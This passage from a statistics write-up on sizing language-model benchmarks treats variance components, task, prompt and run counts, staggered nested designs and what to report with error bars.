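The least certain input to the plan is $\sigma_a^2$, because it is estimated from only four tasks. Its 95% interval extends past the largest possible value, so we try two less extreme values, 0.01 and 0.06. At 0.01, the tasks' true success rates have a standard deviation of 10 points. At 0.06, the standard deviation is about 24 points, the same as if the rates were spread evenly over a range of 85 points.

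The running data are compatible with a variance of either 0.01 or 0.06. By the chi-squared approximation, if the variance were 0.01, a task mean square at least as large as the observed one would occur 11% of the time. If the variance were 0.06, a task mean square no larger than the observed one would occur 35% of the time.

| Between-task variance | Fewest tasks possible | Tasks needed with 2 prompts × 9 responses | Cost |
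|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 12 | 27 | \$3,900 |
| 0.0291 | 33 | 48 | \$7,000 |
| 0.06 | 67 | 82 | \$12,000 |

The number of tasks needed changes threefold, but the design within each task hardly matters. The best number of prompts per task ranges from just under two to about four, but two prompts with nine responses costs at most about 8% more than the best design. It therefore makes sense to build the benchmark in stages, first writing about 20 tasks, then estimating $\sigma_a^2$ again before deciding how many more to commission.

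### A precise mean or precise components?

A plan that gives the most precise score doesn't give the most precise variance components. For a fixed number of responses, the between-prompt variance is best estimated with roughly $\sigma_e^2/\sigma_b^2$ responses per prompt, about 21 here. These two plans both cost about \$7,000, and the standard errors assume normal data with the ANOVA estimates as the true components:

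| Plan | Standard error of the mean | Of the between-task variance | Of the between-prompt variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 tasks, 2 prompts, 9 responses | 0.030 | 0.0094 | 0.0058 |
| 24 tasks, 4 prompts, 21 responses | 0.037 | 0.0099 | 0.0028 |

Using fewer tasks and more prompts halves the error in the estimated between-prompt variance but widens the error bar on the score by about a quarter. That could be worthwhile in a pilot meant to plan later benchmarks. Kishore suggests using six to ten checked paraphrases as the prompts.

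The score's error bar is also uncertain. If task means are normally distributed, a standard error based on $I$ tasks has a relative error of about $1/\sqrt{2(I-1)}$, which is 41% for four tasks, 24% for ten, 13% for 30 and 10% for 48. The t critical value allows for this, falling from 3.18 with four tasks to 2.26 with ten and 2.05 with 30. There is no sharp threshold, but with fewer than about ten tasks, the width of the interval depends heavily on which tasks were sampled. With 30 or more, it is fairly stable unless a few tasks have extreme scores.

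### Staggered nested designs

A balanced nested design has most of its degrees of freedom at the lowest level. If a drug maker tests ten lots, with two samples per lot and two tablets per sample, there are 9 degrees of freedom for lots, 10 for samples and 20 for tablets. A staggered nested design is deliberately unbalanced to spread them more evenly. In this example, it would use two tablets from one sample in each lot and one from the other, which gives 9 degrees of freedom for lots, 10 for samples and 10 for tablets.

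Staggered designs save more measurements as the number of levels grows. With five levels and two branches at each split, a balanced design needs 16 measurements for every top-level unit, while a staggered one needs five. T. R. Bainbridge described staggered designs in 1965 in an industrial quality control journal. *Generalized staggered nested designs for variance components estimation* (2010) calls them the most popular unbalanced nested designs in practice and proposes variants that estimate some components more precisely. They also appear in the ISO standard *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023), which treats the reliability of the overall mean separately from that of the precision estimates.

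A textbook supplement, *Chapter 14. Supplemental Text Material*, works through the drug example. The mean squares for samples and tablets are 0.401 and 0.562, and the coefficient of the variance between samples is 1.33, so the estimate of that variance is (0.401 − 0.562)/1.33 = −0.12. The software's estimate of the variance between lots is 2.03, which weights the two samples in each lot equally. The ordinary ANOVA estimator gives more weight to the sample with two tablets, and its estimate is 2.04.

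This imbalance doesn't harm the error bar on the mean. Every lot has the same internal layout, so the lot means all have the same variance. The pooled mean equals the simple average of the lot means, and if the data are normal, the t interval computed from the lot means is exact.

Staggering down to single responses would suit a benchmark badly, because responses are noisy and easy to collect. The plan with 48 tasks has 864 responses. Dividing the same number among 288 staggered tasks of three responses each would raise the standard error of the between-prompt variance from 0.0058 to 0.016. Staggering makes more sense at the upper levels, where new units are harder to add. For example, 12 suites could each have one task with two prompts and one task with a single prompt, with 20 responses to every prompt. This design gives 11, 12 and 12 degrees of freedom for suites, tasks and prompts, and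 it needs 36 prompts, compared with 48 if every task had two.

### What repeated runs can buy

So far, every response has answered a new item. Running the same item again is cheaper than adding a new one, but it averages out only the model's inconsistency. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured how much this helps on 99 recent programming problems from LeetCode, a practice site for coders. They gave the problems to 16 models under two prompts, five times each, and checked the programs with LeetCode's tests.

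Each problem is an item here, and there are no tasks above it. Let $\sigma_{\text{item}}^2$ be the variance of the problems' true success rates and $\sigma_{\text{run}}^2$ the average variance between runs on one problem. With $N$ problems and $R$ runs of each, the variance of the score is $(\sigma_{\text{item}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{run}}^2/R)/N$. Going from one run to infinitely many therefore divides the variance by

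$$1 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}$$

Zhou and colleagues call this the ceiling. They estimated both variances by the method of moments. Under the more detailed prompt, the ceiling for the 14 models with comparable settings ranged from 1.05 to 1.71, with a median of 1.34. Unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by 14% for the median model and by at most 23% for any model. The intraclass correlation, the share of variance that lies between problems, ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. Repeats help little because, on average, the models either passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

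Treating each model's 495 runs as independent gave intervals about half as wide as they should be for performance on new problems, but about twice as wide as necessary for performance on the 99 problems themselves. Paired comparisons that resampled whole problems left 12 of the 15 gaps between neighbouring models on the leaderboard unresolved.

Their formula for the best number of runs has the same form as the ones above:

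$$R = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{item}}^2}\cdot\frac{\text{cost of a problem}}{\text{cost of a run}}}$$

Five runs are the best choice only if a new problem costs about 88 times as much as a run. But a wrong guess about this ratio widens the interval only slightly. With five runs, the interval is 1.3% wider if problems cost ten times that much, and 9% wider if they cost a tenth as much. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to estimate the variance components. Two or three runs make this possible, and a single run already gives a valid interval for new problems.

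The ceiling would probably be higher at a higher temperature, or on a benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty. These models ran at a temperature of about 0.3, lower than researchers usually set when they sample many programs per problem.

*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a rule for choosing the number of repeats. It involves running 100 items ten times each, then picking the number of repeats that makes the remaining run noise far smaller than the variance of the item averages. The rule shows when further repeats become pointless, but it leaves out the cost of items. Well before that point, spending the money on new items might have added more precision.

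Messing found similarly small returns when projecting the error of a safety benchmark. Using three prompts and three AI judges instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats cut it by only another 3%, at 120 times the original cost.

### How many wordings to sample

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *RELIABLEEVAL*, propose a way to choose the number of prompt variants. They describe a model's scores over many equivalent prompts by their moments, chiefly the mean and variance, and ask how many prompts it takes to estimate these well. They call this a "method of moments", but it is different from Henderson's equations.

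Their recipe is:

1. Set an acceptable error, such as 0.01, and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, such as 10%.
2. Define the changes that leave the meaning alone, such as paraphrased instructions or reordered answer choices.
3. Run one inexpensive reference model on a large number of variants, such as 100. Find the smallest subset size at which the subsets' moments nearly always fall within the acceptable error of the full set's.
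4. Run every model on that many randomly chosen variants and report the distribution of scores.

The number of prompts needed depends heavily on the model. On MMLU, the variance of scores across prompts ranged from under 0.0001 to 0.0031 across five models. The recipe's percentile rule amounts to keeping the mean within one point 95% of the time, which requires four prompts at a variance of 0.0001 and about 119 at 0.0031. Choosing the number of prompts with a reference model that is insensitive to wording could therefore leave far too few for the other models.

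The recipe also gives too few prompts when many are needed, because the subsets come from the same 100 variants that serve as the truth. The error must therefore shrink to zero as a subset approaches the full 100. For the variance of 0.0031, the recipe would give about 55 prompts instead of 119. An error of 0.01 is also a very loose standard for the variance itself, since all the variances Lior and colleagues report are below 0.006. In practice, the recipe gives enough prompts to estimate the mean precisely, but not the variance.

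Unlike the ANOVA estimators, the recipe doesn't subtract response noise. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, each prompt variant also drew a new set of 1,000 questions, so the variance over "prompts" includes differences between questions. The recipe also doesn't cover new tasks.

### What to publish

When scores are right or wrong, readers can recompute an error bar from the number of responses and the number correct for each prompt, because these counts determine every mean square in the nested analysis. For the running data, that is nine pairs of numbers. For scores on a finer scale, readers also need the variance within each prompt. For a comparison between models, or a design with shared items, they need the individual responses with labels for item, prompt and task.

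Some reporting guidelines already cover parts of this. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (2025), on using language models to screen research papers, recommends a complete table of right and wrong classifications for every model, data set and prompt. It also recommends stating how each interval was calculated and how invalid outputs are scored. For software engineering, *SafeLLM4SE* (2026) requires reporting the number of runs, the sampling procedure and the stopping rule. The stopping rule matters because someone who keeps adding tasks until the interval looks narrow will tend to stop when the estimated variance is too low by chance.

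A full account of a nested benchmark would give:

- the number of responses and the mean score for every prompt, grouped by task
- any items or templates that appear more than once
- which mean the score is, and which wider domain it is meant to describe
- the estimator of the components, and whether it sets negative values to zero
- the standard error, its degrees of freedom and the confidence level
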